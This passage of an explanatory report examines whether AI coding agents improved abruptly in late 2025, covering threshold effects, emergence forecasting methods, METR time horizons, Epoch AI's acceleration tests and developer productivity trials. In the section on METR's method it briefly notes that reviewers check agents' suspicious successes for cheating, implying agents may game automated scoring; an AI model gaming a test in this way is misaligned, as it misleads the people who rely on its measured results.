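The second user starts to benefit at a success rate of 82% per step and gains steadily from there. At 97%, the second user has most of the possible benefit, while the first is still losing time. Both could accurately describe the same series of models, the first user as a sudden change and the second as slow progress. The example assumes that faults are easy to find and do not spoil later steps. Otherwise, the second user's position becomes more like the first's.

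This gives the yardstick view a good way to explain why METR's curve and users' impressions could differ. METR's time horizon is also based on success at whole tasks, but the task length it refers to grows as agents improve, while a programmer's daily tasks stay roughly the same length. As the horizon passes that length, success on those tasks goes from rare to usual, even if the horizon grows at a steady rate.

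Users' opinions are also a measure, and they may have thresholds too. Willison sorts a range of success rates into two categories when he describes agents going from "often-work to mostly-work". Schaeffer and colleagues noted in 2023 that they knew of no studies testing whether human judgement has such thresholds. If it does, people may report a bigger change than the time they saved would show.

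Although an all-or-nothing standard predicts a steep rise at some point, it cannot by itself explain when the rise comes or why so many people notice it together. Programmers wanted working code both before and after November 2025. The rise is also not instantaneous, since even under the constant-risk rule it takes several doublings of the time horizon.

A smooth curve under one measure also does not prove that progress was steady, because no scale of capability has equal units. Better evidence would be a correct prediction of the later jump, made from a measure chosen in advance.

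### Predicting a jump from weaker models

Wei wrote that smooth measures would be very valuable if they could predict the all-or-nothing score, but at the time he had seen no substantial evidence that they could. Two groups have since shown that results from weaker models can give some warning of a jump.

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, looked for successes too rare for an ordinary test to detect. Their method, PassUntil, has a model answer the same question repeatedly and checks each answer until one or two pass. If two passes take 6,000 attempts, the estimated success rate is 2/6,000, or about 0.03%. To limit computation, they stop after about 100,000 attempts.

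The researchers repeat this for every question with several small models, and then fit a curve. If the loss falls as a power of model size N, the success rate should follow

success rate = exp(−c × N^(−α)),

where c and α are constants to estimate from the small models. Taking logarithms twice turns this into a straight line:

ln(−ln(success rate)) = ln c − α × ln N.

Extending the line gives a prediction for a larger model. In the table of five-digit answers, −ln(success rate) is 8 for the first model and 4 for the second. A researcher who had only those two values and expected the halving to continue would predict success rates of 14% and 37% for the next two models. On an ordinary test of 100 questions, the first two models would probably have scored about zero and two, which is too few correct answers to base a prediction on.

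Hu and colleagues fitted their curves to models with 0.03 to 1.5 billion parameters and used them to predict the results of a model with 2.4 billion. They improved most of the predictions by fitting each question separately, since models start getting easy questions right while they still fail hard ones. Where models passed too rarely, they also used the loss on the correct answer. On a test of writing short programs, they predicted a success rate of 5.987%, and the larger model scored 5.990%.

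That was the best of four results. For a second series of models on the same programming test, the method predicted 4.40% and the true figure was 4.28%. On a test of understanding dates, it predicted 0.352% and the true figure was 0.346%. On a test of guessing films from emoji, its prediction of 0.311% was 19% higher than the true figure of 0.261%.

The method also predicted only a short way ahead. The larger model had 1.6 times as many parameters as the largest model used for the fit, and took about 2.6 times as much compute to train because Hu and colleagues increased the training data in proportion to size. It still solved only 6% of the programming problems, so the experiment did not test whether the method can predict the steep part of a rise.

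Some tasks did not follow the straight line. In five of eight tests with deliberately unusual patterns, performance improved faster with model size than the formula predicts, so a forecast from small models would have been too low. Hu and colleagues call this faster improvement accelerated emergence. In the other three tests, the smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 attempts.

Hu and colleagues proved that if every step of a task follows their formula, growth slows relative to the straight line, because the easy steps drive the early gains and the hardest step later limits progress on the whole task. Under their formula, then, having many steps cannot explain this acceleration. They suggest instead that a model contains several ways of solving a problem, and that a better one takes over as the model grows. A curve based on this idea fitted the results well, but they did not look inside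 the models to confirm it.

Snell and colleagues used fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on examples of one task. A model that scores at chance when it sees only a few examples in its instructions may beat chance after fine-tuning. With more fine-tuning data, even weaker models can do it. Snell and colleagues turned this shift into a forecast in four steps:

1. Save copies of a small model at different stages of training, all of which still perform at or near chance on the task.
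2. Fine-tune each copy on different amounts of task data.
3. For each amount of data D, estimate the loss E at which fine-tuned performance starts to rise. They found that E(D) = k × (ln D)^α + C fits well, with k, α and C as constants to estimate.
4. Extend this curve down to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt. The result is the loss at which a model should start to succeed without fine-tuning.

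They fitted the curve to copies of a 3-billion-parameter model and checked the forecasts against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. On all four benchmarks, the predicted loss was within 0.1 of the true value. They then removed the most advanced copies to see how early a forecast could succeed. Forecasts succeeded with about a quarter of the necessary training compute for MMLU and for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and with about half for tests of common sense and grammar. A developer who quadruples compute with each generation would therefore get at most one generation's notice.

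Snell and colleagues also tried a harder case, the difficult programming benchmark APPS. The Llama 2 models, with up to 70 billion parameters, solved at most 0.16% of its problems. The researchers forecast that a model trained in the same way would begin to succeed at about 325 billion parameters, with a plausible range of 250 to 500 billion, but they had no such model to test this.

Forecasting gets much easier once a score has begun to rise. As Snell and colleagues note, OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's results from models trained with a thousandth of its compute, but only for tasks on which the smaller models already had some success. Later researchers have tried other signals. Berti and colleagues describe a 2024 method that predicts a model's loss from its compute, then its test scores from the loss. Its errors were about 5% for a 7-billion-parameter model and 10% for a 13-billion-parameter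 one.

These results support part of the yardstick view. Some abilities that look absent on ordinary tests are improving in ways that more sensitive tests can detect, so a developer who looks for these gains can get a warning. But the warnings gave little notice, and the cases of accelerated emergence show that they can also be wrong.

Either method would have been hard to use to predict the change in coding agents in late 2025, because both rely on a series of models that differ mainly in size and amount of training. Successive agents also differ in training methods and supporting software. Snell and colleagues warn that fine-tuning may reveal less about agents, which have to combine many skills.

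Users could still apply the idea behind PassUntil by repeatedly running a task that agents nearly always fail. If success rises from one attempt in 200 to one in 20 with the next model, the task may soon be worth delegating, even though a single attempt with each model would probably have failed both times. This is practical for short tasks with automatic tests. But 6,000 attempts at a task that takes an agent ten minutes would take 1,000 hours of running time. And when only an expert can judge the result, as with the choice of a research question, the expert would have to read every attempt.

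## The view that progress itself sped up

The third explanation for the change of late 2025 is that AI systems had begun to improve faster. If so, later models should score above the trend set before the change. Two measures have long enough records to test this: METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. Both began rising faster in 2024, not in late 2025.

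### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR first measures how long each task takes people. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to finish as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which a few very slow attempts affect less than they would an ordinary average. The contractors start without background knowledge, so a two-hour task is closer to two hours' work for a new hire than for someone who knows the project.

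AI agents then attempt the same tasks, typically six times each. A program scores the results, and reviewers check suspicious successes for cheating. METR fits a curve to each agent's record, which Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write as

ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t),

where p is the agent's chance of completing a task that takes a person t minutes. The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success, which is zero when success and failure are equally likely. α stands for the agent's ability, and β for how quickly its odds fall as tasks get longer. Setting the right side to zero gives the 50% time horizon:

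t = 2^(α/β).

An imaginary agent with a 50% horizon of two hours and a β of 0.6 would complete about 65% of one-hour tasks and 35% of four-hour tasks. An 80% success rate corresponds to log-odds of ln 4, or about 1.39, which the agent would reach on tasks 2.3 doublings shorter than two hours. Its 80% horizon would therefore be about 24 minutes. METR publishes both 50% and 80% horizons and finds that they have followed very similar trends.

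The fit does not use release dates. METR plots the horizons against time only afterwards, so the exponential growth on its chart comes from the data rather than the curve.

The choice of curve matters little for ranking models. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applies METR's method to mathematical puzzles and compares it with a curve on which success falls exponentially with the time humans need. The two gave nearly the same rankings and similar horizons. But the horizons also depend on which people and problems the test uses, so a figure from one benchmark does not apply to another.

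### A trend that got steeper

METR's first paper on time horizons, in March 2025, covered models released since 2019 and found that their time horizons had doubled about every seven months. An exponential curve fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would have meant that the doubling time kept shrinking. Later estimates of the doubling time are shorter. The first three rows of the table use doubling times from a forum post, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025). The last row uses METR's own figure, from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

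| Period | Doubling time | Growth in a year at that pace |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run average up to 2025 | about 7 months | 3.3 times |
| 2024 | about 6 months | 3.9 times |
| January to August 2025 | about 4.4 months | 6.5 times |
| As reported in November 2026 | about 3.6 months | 10 times |

The change looks gradual. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt judged that progress that year had been perhaps 50% faster than before, without any very large jumps. There had been reasonable arguments for expecting such a jump, since companies were greatly expanding reinforcement learning. An eight-hour time horizon by that summer had seemed possible, but GPT-5 reached two hours and 17 minutes.

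By November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues found horizons of up to 27 hours among public models, compared with about an hour in March 2025. They measured the later figure on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. METR had changed its task suite once before, in version 1.1, which added 73 tasks to the original 170 and removed 15, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). The rows of the table therefore do not all come from the same test, and changes in the tasks could explain part of any difference between them.

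### Epoch AI's tests for acceleration

Progress on a chart can appear to speed up merely because someone chose to start the chart in a slow period. A curve with more bends will also always fit past data better than a straight line. Epoch AI tried to guard against this second problem in its April 2026 study by testing how well different curves predicted data that had not been used to fit them.

The study used four measures. The first was the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is scaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. The second was the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon. Epoch AI built the third from several mathematics benchmarks and the fourth from WeirdML V2, in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems. Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure, with the score y as a function of time t.

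| Curve | Formula | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | a + bt | constant speed |
| Reasoning split | one line for reasoning models, one for the others | a possible jump and a new speed |
| Piecewise line | a straight line with at most one break | constant speed, or one change |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | speed rises, but ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | speed rises by the same amount each year |
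| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | speed keeps rising, at a rate set by p |
| Exponential | a + b × e^(ct) | speed rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbola | a + b/(t₀ − t) | the score becomes infinite at date t₀ |

The study first takes the logarithm of METR's horizon, so a straight line for that measure means a constant doubling time. If the line steepens, the doubling time is shrinking.

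Epoch AI tested how well each curve could forecast. It fitted the curve to the data up to a given date, predicted the scores of later models, and measured the error, then added one more observation and repeated the process. The main criterion, chosen in advance, was the error over the next six months. The broad conclusions were the same across four ways of preparing the data, which included counting only record-setting models or only the main releases of the three leading companies.

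On the first three measures, the reasoning split, which combines a jump with a trend two to three times faster, gave the best predictions overall. Several other accelerating curves also did well, so the results do not show whether progress sped up once or kept speeding up. The method also does not entirely remove hindsight. The predictions were for unseen data, but Epoch AI chose which curves to test in 2026, when reasoning models were already known to have been important.

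On WeirdML V2, a single straight line gave the best predictions. The benchmark gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. It also covers only about a year before reasoning models, so a break in the trend would be hard to detect. The result is therefore weak evidence that progress did not speed up on some kinds of work. It is consistent, though, with the other three measures' heavy reliance on programming and mathematics, the areas best suited to reinforcement learning.

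Epoch AI had dated the change in an earlier analysis of its index, using 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025. It kept the 17 that had set a record and fitted two straight lines that had to meet at a bend:

y = a + bt + c × max(0, t − t*).

Here b is the speed before the bend, b + c is the speed after it, and t* is the date of the bend. Of 5,000 candidate dates, 8 April 2024 gave the smallest errors. The index rose by about 8 points a year before that date and about 15 points a year afterwards.

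The bent line fit the data better than a single straight line by a fair margin, even after a penalty for its extra parameters. It also did better in 80% to 90% of random resamples of the data, depending on the penalty. The size and date of the speed-up are much less certain, with 90% intervals of 1.3 to 3.1 times and March 2023 to August 2024. Epoch AI did not compare the bent line with a smooth exponential, which would have no distinct breakpoint. The same method found a smaller speed-up of 40% in METR's time horizon, in October 2024.

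Surprisingly, the interval for the index ends before September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. The method may be the reason, because it fits two lines that have to meet, which cannot represent a jump. Epoch AI updated the analysis with data up to September 2026, fitting separate lines for reasoning models and other models, and found that they improved by 14 and 6 points a year respectively. On the day o1-mini came out, the reasoning line stood at 137.3 and the other at 132.6, a gap of 4.7 points, or about nine months of progress at the slower speed. Extended backwards, the two lines cross in early February 2024, seven months before the first reasoning models were released. If the lines have to meet, an abrupt jump in September could therefore appear as a change in slope in the spring.

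A faster rise on benchmarks may also overstate the gain in ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from Epoch AI's index with figures OpenAI and Google had published about their internal AI use. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times as long as those based on the companies' figures. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolation predicted. Because the extrapolated horizons were converted from another scale rather than measured by METR, the comparison is mainly evidence against reading the curves too literally. METR has found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a program scores it.

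### Whether the scale has equal units

The objection that no scale of capability has equal units applies to Epoch AI's finding that its index rose by 8 points a year and then by 15. If every point below the April 2024 level counted as 1.85 points, the index would show steady progress throughout. The rescaled index would rank every model in the same order. It could also predict the same success rates, provided the difficulty of each question was rescaled in the same way, so no test result could show which index was right.

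Measuring capability in human working time is meant to solve this problem, because the unit comes from outside the test. But an extra hour of human work may not always add the same difficulty for an AI. Nguyen and Fithian checked this with METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs. In METR's formula, difficulty rises in a straight line with log₂(t), where t is the human working time. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the line with a flexible curve, shared by all the AIs, that could rise at any rate but never fall.

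The fitted curve was nearly flat for tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes, and close to a straight line elsewhere. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains and look the same on METR's chart. The new models also outperformed METR-style formulas on all twelve measures of accuracy when predicting results on groups of tasks left out of the fit. Much of the improvement came from better predictions for AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

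Throughout the period just before METR's supposed break, the leading models were in the flat stretch, where the time humans need for a task is a poor guide to its difficulty. In the METR figures that Epoch AI used, GPT-4 had a horizon of about 5 minutes in March 2023, and an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet had one of about 30 minutes in October 2024. The break might have appeared only because the models left that range.

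Another result in the same paper makes this less likely. Nguyen and Fithian plotted each AI's ability, α, without converting it into time. After rescaling, these scores almost matched METR's published horizons. The straight-line formula uses an agent's results on tasks of every length, which seems to have kept the flat stretch from distorting it much. A bend in METR's chart is therefore probably a bend in ability on these tasks. The paper does not dispute the exponential growth. But ability here is measured in log-odds of success, so the question of whether equal steps represent equal progress still applies.

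The two breaks in 2024 also confirm each other less strongly than they seem to. Both series use similar formulas to turn success rates into scores, and both follow models from the same few companies. Both also rose slowly in the 13 months after GPT-4 came out in March 2023. The best score on Epoch AI's index rose by less than 1.5 points, and METR's best horizon went only from 5.4 to 8.6 minutes. Almost any later progress looks fast by comparison. In the 15 months before GPT-4, the best score on Epoch AI's index had climbed about 17 points, although the scores of those early models are very uncertain.

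METR's longer record allows a comparison that excludes the lull. Between GPT-2 in November 2019 and GPT-4 in March 2023, the horizon doubled in a little under six months on average. That is faster than the seven-month average but clearly slower than the 4.4 months of 2025 or the 3.6 months reported in 2026. The comparison suggests that the lull explains some of METR's speed-up but not all of it, though it is rough because GPT-2's horizon was only about two seconds, with a very wide margin of error.

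GPT-4.5, the strongest model in Epoch AI's non-reasoning series, scored 137.6 in February 2025. The reasoning model o1 had scored 142.7 two months earlier, and the two models' 90% intervals do not overlap. Stretching the scale would not change which model is ahead, so the evidence that reasoning models brought a jump is better than the evidence about how fast progress went afterwards.

### How precise the horizons are

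Errors in the human times affect the level of METR's curve far more than its slope. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. Accounting for people's failed attempts, however, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

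The contrast arises because the trend is plotted on a logarithmic scale, where multiplying every horizon by the same factor moves the line up without making it steeper. If every task really takes 2.3 times as long as METR estimates, every horizon should be 2.3 times longer. At one doubling every 3.6 months, that equals about four months of progress. The error is modest when estimating how fast AI is improving, but it matters more when judging whether an agent can do a full day's work, because a horizon estimated at three and a half hours would really be eight.

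An error that grows with task length could change the slope. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger people, though this cannot be checked with the public data. If so, their quick times would make long tasks look shorter than they are, and METR would be underestimating both the latest horizons and the speed of progress. METR also averages only successful attempts, which could have the same effect if mostly stronger people succeed on the hardest tasks.

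The long tasks are also the least well measured. METR's *February 2026 progress report* states that most tasks behind the original estimates took people eight hours or less. Of the 31 tasks in version 1.1 that METR put at eight hours or more, only five have lengths measured from people's attempts, and the rest have estimated lengths, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*.

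By early 2026 the best agents were completing most of the suite. When an agent succeeds at nearly everything, a few results on the longest tasks determine the task length at which its estimated success rate falls to 50%. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, by Cotra (2026) of METR, reports that the 95% interval for this length ran from 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6, with an estimate of about 12 hours. That range covers 3.6 doublings, or more than a year of progress at the recent pace. In May, METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

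Running the same tasks more often would do little to narrow the intervals. Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of cases an AI either succeeded at every attempt at a task or failed at every one, whereas a formula like METR's would predict about 60%. Further attempts therefore mostly repeat the first result, and narrower intervals require new long tasks, which are expensive to make. Beyond the range measured so far, the relation between human time and difficulty could also turn flat or steep again, which would make the horizon seem to leap or stall even if the models were improving at the same rate.

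Cotra's forecasts show how hard it is to tell a faster trend from the old one at this range. In January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours, Cotra calculated that the trend since 2019 pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Allowing for a possible speed-up, Cotra guessed 24. Two months later, Opus 4.6 made that guess look much too low. But the highest figure in METR's November update was 27 hours, whereas doubling every 3.6 months for a full year would have raised the horizon from five hours to about 50. The November tasks were harder, so the figures are not strictly comparable.

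### From a break in 2024 to a change in late 2025

If progress sped up between the spring and autumn of 2024, users noticed more than a year later. The models they credited were also unremarkable on Epoch AI's index. Epoch AI found that the best scores had followed one straight line since September 2024. Opus 4.5 scored 150 in November 2025, when the line was at 154. That matched GPT-5, which OpenAI had released in August, and GPT-5.1 scored slightly less. The index combines many kinds of test, so a model could still have been exceptional at everyday programming.

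The delay is compatible with a threshold, because even a faster trend takes time to bring agents to the level at which delegating to them is worthwhile. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the threshold for ordinary programming is a horizon of about four hours. Starting from 30 minutes in October 2024 and doubling every 4.4 months, agents' horizon would reach four hours in November 2025. At the old pace of doubling every seven months, it would have done so in July 2026. A change of speed in 2024 can therefore determine when usefulness changes, even if the change of speed isn't visible when it happens.

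On the yardstick view, the delay depends on the unit used to measure progress. Going from half an hour to one hour and going from four hours to eight are both doublings, so they are equal steps on METR's chart. Measured in hours of work handed over, the first is a gain of 30 minutes and the second a gain of four hours. By that measure, most of the gain comes late even if the doubling time never changes. A defender of this view can also argue that the 2024 break need not have had any consequence, since redrawing the scale would remove it. But the view does not explain why the reports came at around the same time.

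The delay is hardest to explain for those who think that faster progress alone explains the change. They must either give the 2024 speed-up an indirect role, in bringing thresholds forward, or posit a second break in the trend close to November 2025. A moderate jump at that time could have gone undetected, since the interval for Opus 4.5 on METR's original suite ran from under two hours to about 20. There is also some direct evidence of a second break. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

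Epoch AI's public scores allow a rough check of this view. Anthropic's best model gained about 13 points a year between February 2024 and September 2025, and about 22 points a year from then until Fable 5 in June 2026. The best score from any company stayed close to its straight-line trend over the same months, so part of Anthropic's gain was catching up. Ending instead with Opus 4.8, released 12 days before Fable 5, cuts the later pace to about 16 points a year. The evidence in these scores for a second speed-up in late 2025 therefore depends largely on Fable 5, which programmers could not use until June 2026.

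## Coding: what changed in late 2025

The coding agents that programmers praised at the end of 2025 ran on new models. In November, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. OpenAI then released GPT-5.2 in December. On METR's tests, these models performed about as well as the existing trend predicted. It is less clear how much faster they made programmers, or in which months people started using them.

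### Time horizons, release by release

METR measured GPT-5's 50% time horizon as 2 hours 17 minutes on its original task suite and 3 hours 34 minutes on version 1.1, which has more long tasks. This table uses version 1.1 throughout, because comparing GPT-5's original figure with later models' version 1.1 results would exaggerate their progress. The first results for o3, GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). The corrected figures come from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which took them from METR's data file in October 2026.

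| Model | Release | 50% horizon, first result | 50% horizon, corrected (95% interval) | 80% horizon, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 2.0 hours | – | – |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 4.9 hours (2.7 to 10.4) | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 6.6 hours | 5.9 hours (3.3 to 13.6) | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 14.5 hours | 12.0 hours (5.3 to 61) | 70 minutes |

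METR made the correction in March 2026. Its fitting method had penalized steep curves, which made every curve slightly too shallow and inflated the 50% horizons of the strongest models. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, according to METR (2026).

METR's time horizon measurements show no unusual jump in November 2025. On version 1.1 of its task suite, horizons had doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Opus 4.5 came out three and a half months after GPT-5, so the trend predicted a horizon of about 6.4 hours. METR's first result was 5.3 hours, about a month behind the trend. On the original suite, which had a slower trend, Opus 4.5 reached 4.8 hours compared with a predicted 3.6 or so, about two months ahead. Both gaps are small compared with the uncertainty in the measurements. METR also described GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as an "on-trend improvement" over GPT-5.

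The step to Opus 4.6 in February looks much larger. The corrected horizon rose from 4.9 to 12 hours in two and a half months, while the trend predicted about 7.4. That would put Opus 4.6 about three months ahead of the trend. But when METR excluded the roughly 15% of tasks that are publicly available, Opus 4.6's horizon fell to 7 hours and 11 minutes, close to the trend, while most models' horizons changed by no more than 5% to 10%.

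The difference came almost entirely from RE-Bench, a set of five machine-learning tasks that mostly involve optimising a result. On four of these tasks, Opus 4.5 succeeded in none to half of its attempts, and Opus 4.6 in 86% to 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR thinks the scores are legitimate. Opus 4.6 may simply be unusually good at optimisation. That would be valuable to people who do such work, but it is weak evidence of a leap in everyday programming.

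Failures on very easy tasks can also raise the 50% horizon. When METR recalculated Opus 4.6's horizon as if it had passed every task under 15 minutes, the estimate fell from 12 hours to 9. A few failures on short tasks make the fitted curve slope more gently, so it falls to 50% at a longer task length. Removing those failures makes the curve steeper, which lowers the 50% horizon but nearly doubles the 80% horizon, to over two hours.

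The 80% horizon depends less on the few very long tasks. It rose from 49 minutes for Opus 4.5 to 70 for Opus 4.6, and the trend predicted about 74. A reader commenting on *METR Time Horizons*, an online post from early 2026, also observed that Opus 4.6's 80% horizon lies roughly on the straight line through o3 and GPT-5.2 in METR's chart.

### What longer horizons meant for everyday tasks

The success rate at a fixed task length matters more to a programmer than the horizon. METR's formula gives this rate once the slope of the curve is known, and the slope can be calculated from the gap between a model's 50% and 80% horizons. The table below assumes that GPT-5's curve had the same slope as Opus 4.5's.

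| Model | Success on one-hour tasks | Success on five-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 73% | 44% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 77% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 81% | 63% |

Under the model of delegation, a user who spends 15 minutes instructing an agent and checking its work on a one-hour task saves an average of 29 minutes with GPT-5 and 31 with Opus 4.5. So agents were already well past the usefulness threshold on tasks like METR's before November.

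Most real work is harder for agents than METR's tasks. Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph* that these tasks are all scored automatically and rarely punish a single mistake. No model in METR's first paper succeeded more than 30% of the time on the messier half of the original tasks. The people whose times METR used as the human baseline were also new to the work. METR's own engineers were 5 to 18 times faster than some of them on problems from METR's code.

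A task that takes an hour for someone who knows the project may therefore count as five hours or more on METR's scale. If checking still takes 15 minutes, the savings in the five-hour column are 11 minutes with GPT-5, 15 with Opus 4.5 and 23 with Opus 4.6. The savings more than double over six months, but most of the gain comes with Opus 4.6 in February, after programmers had already announced the change.

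Witkin concludes that the benchmark cannot be fixed. The argument is strongest against reading a horizon as the amount of human work an agent can replace. It is weaker against using horizons to judge whether one model improved on the last by more than usual, because both attempted the same tasks. A remaining concern is that models may have seen some of the tasks in training. Witkin estimates that there was some risk of this for almost two thirds of the tasks from HCAST, which is the largest part of the original suite if its very short exercises are excluded. METR's recalculation on private tasks suggests that any such exposure made little difference to the 50% horizons of most models.

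METR's tests could still have missed what users noticed. On METR's tasks, an agent works alone from clear instructions until it submits an answer. A programmer may care more whether it asks for help at the right moment or writes code that someone else can read. If models suddenly improved in these ways, users could benefit a lot even if the measured time horizon barely changed.

### Did programmers work faster?

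METR has also tried to measure directly how much AI speeds up developers. In early 2025 it ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers, who listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects. METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for, and the developers recorded how long each task took. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but the developers estimated afterwards that AI had made them about 20% faster.

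Those tools are long out of date, but the misjudgement is still relevant because most of the evidence for an abrupt change in late 2025 is programmers' impressions of their own work. In this trial, such impressions were wrong even about the direction of the effect.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten developers from the first trial and 47 new ones. They worked on over 800 tasks in 143 code repositories, including smaller and newer projects than those in the first trial. METR (2026) reports that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI (interval 38% less to 9% more), and the new developers took 4% less (interval 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no effect, although the returning developers' result is very different from the 19% slowdown in the first trial.

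By late 2025, many developers did not want to work without AI. Some refused to join a METR study because it would have barred them from using AI on about half their tasks. Between 30% and 50% of developers said they had held back some tasks from the study for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

A few missing tasks of this kind can hide a large benefit. Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Eight take two hours with or without AI. The other two take two hours with AI and 20 hours without. AI reduces the total from 56 hours to 20, but if the developer submits only the first eight tasks, the trial will show no benefit.

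Other problems made the results harder to interpret. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably also discouraged people from taking part. Some participants were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Developers who ran agents often did unrelated work while they waited, so they struggled to say how much time a task had taken. Some also said that the quality of their finished work, such as the number of tests or amount of documentation, differed with and without AI, which measuring time does not capture.

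METR believes the true speedup was probably larger than its estimates, and its *Progress Report* (2026) states that recent models "cause material acceleration". In its fuller account, however, METR calls the data "only very weak evidence" about the size of any increase since early 2025. This caution seems right, because the selection that probably hid a benefit also makes its size impossible to calculate.

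*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) looked separately at the submitted tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, based on predictions they made before they knew whether they could use it. The estimated speedup was 12% on those tasks, against 6% overall. The largest estimated speedup for any developer was 25%. Developers could apparently tell to some extent which tasks would benefit, which supports METR's view that the missing tasks mattered. But the gains on the submitted tasks were far smaller than the tenfold improvements some programmers described.

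The trial also cannot show when the change happened, because METR's main estimates combine work from different months and developers had been adopting agents throughout 2025. Even comparing tasks from before and after November could understate any improvement. If better models arrived that month, developers would probably have withheld more of the tasks where AI helped most.

METR is considering designs that would reduce the problem. Shorter experiments with higher pay might persuade developers to go without AI for a while, and giving them a fixed set of tasks would stop them from choosing what to submit. Assigning each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing would also prevent selective submission, but would make it harder to recruit people who refuse to work without AI. METR has also tried to estimate an upper limit on the time saved, using 5,305 records of its own staff's Claude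 Code sessions.

### What programmers reported

Accounts of late 2025 agree that coding agents improved, but they differ about when. In *November Inflection*, Martin Fowler attributes most of the improvement to Opus 4.5 and Claude Code. He also says that OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in November, though it came out in December, a minor error that shows how easily people can remember two releases as one event. Fowler quotes the programmer Adam Tornhill, who wrote his last lines of code by hand "sometime in late 2025" without realizing they would be his last. Since then, agents have written the code under his direction.

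LeadDev's *Why GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 are a leap forward for coding* (2026) collected several more reports in January. Gergely Orosz, who writes a newsletter for software engineers, called the November and December releases "the tipping point where AI got really good at generating code". Peter Steinberger, who created a widely used document toolkit, said the largest change came in December and called the step from GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 "massive". In May he had been amazed when a prompt produced code that worked the first time, but by the end of the year he expected it to.

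METR measured GPT-5.2's time horizon at about 1.8 times GPT-5's, and the trend predicted a little under a doubling over the four months between them. So a gain that felt massive to an expert user was ordinary on METR's scale. The threshold view predicts this when a tool goes from needing frequent correction to usually working. Another possible explanation is that GPT-5.2 had improved in ways METR did not test.

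*An AI Odyssey, Part 4*, a post on John D. Cook's blog, reports two improvements in AI coding, one in the summer of 2025 and another in December and January. It estimates that AI helped with 20% of the coding effort in August and about 60% by the time of writing. The post describes work with OpenAI's Codex, not Claude Code, on a research project where writing the code was part of the discovery.

The rise in AI's share of the effort from 20% in August to 60% in early 2026 would have at most doubled the author's speed. If using AI took none of the author's time, the author would have worked 1.25 times as fast as without it at 20%, and 2.5 times as fast at 60%. Any time spent instructing and checking the agent would have reduced the gain. The benefit was also uneven. Adding one new capability took four days instead of an expected two months, while on other problems the agent missed the larger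 picture or wrote far more code than necessary.

These people are prominent or unusually interested in AI, and journalists tend to quote those who have something striking to report, so we can't tell from their accounts how typical they were. Their agreement shows that something changed for many heavy users within a few months, though the dates they give range from the summer to January.

### What adoption figures can show

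Counts of use would avoid some of these problems. METR's February update mentions that Claude Code wrote roughly 4% of commits (saved sets of changes to a project) on GitHub, the largest site for storing and sharing code. That is a high share for a product that was about a year old, but it is little evidence that the whole profession had switched, even allowing for other agents and for AI-written code saved under a person's name.

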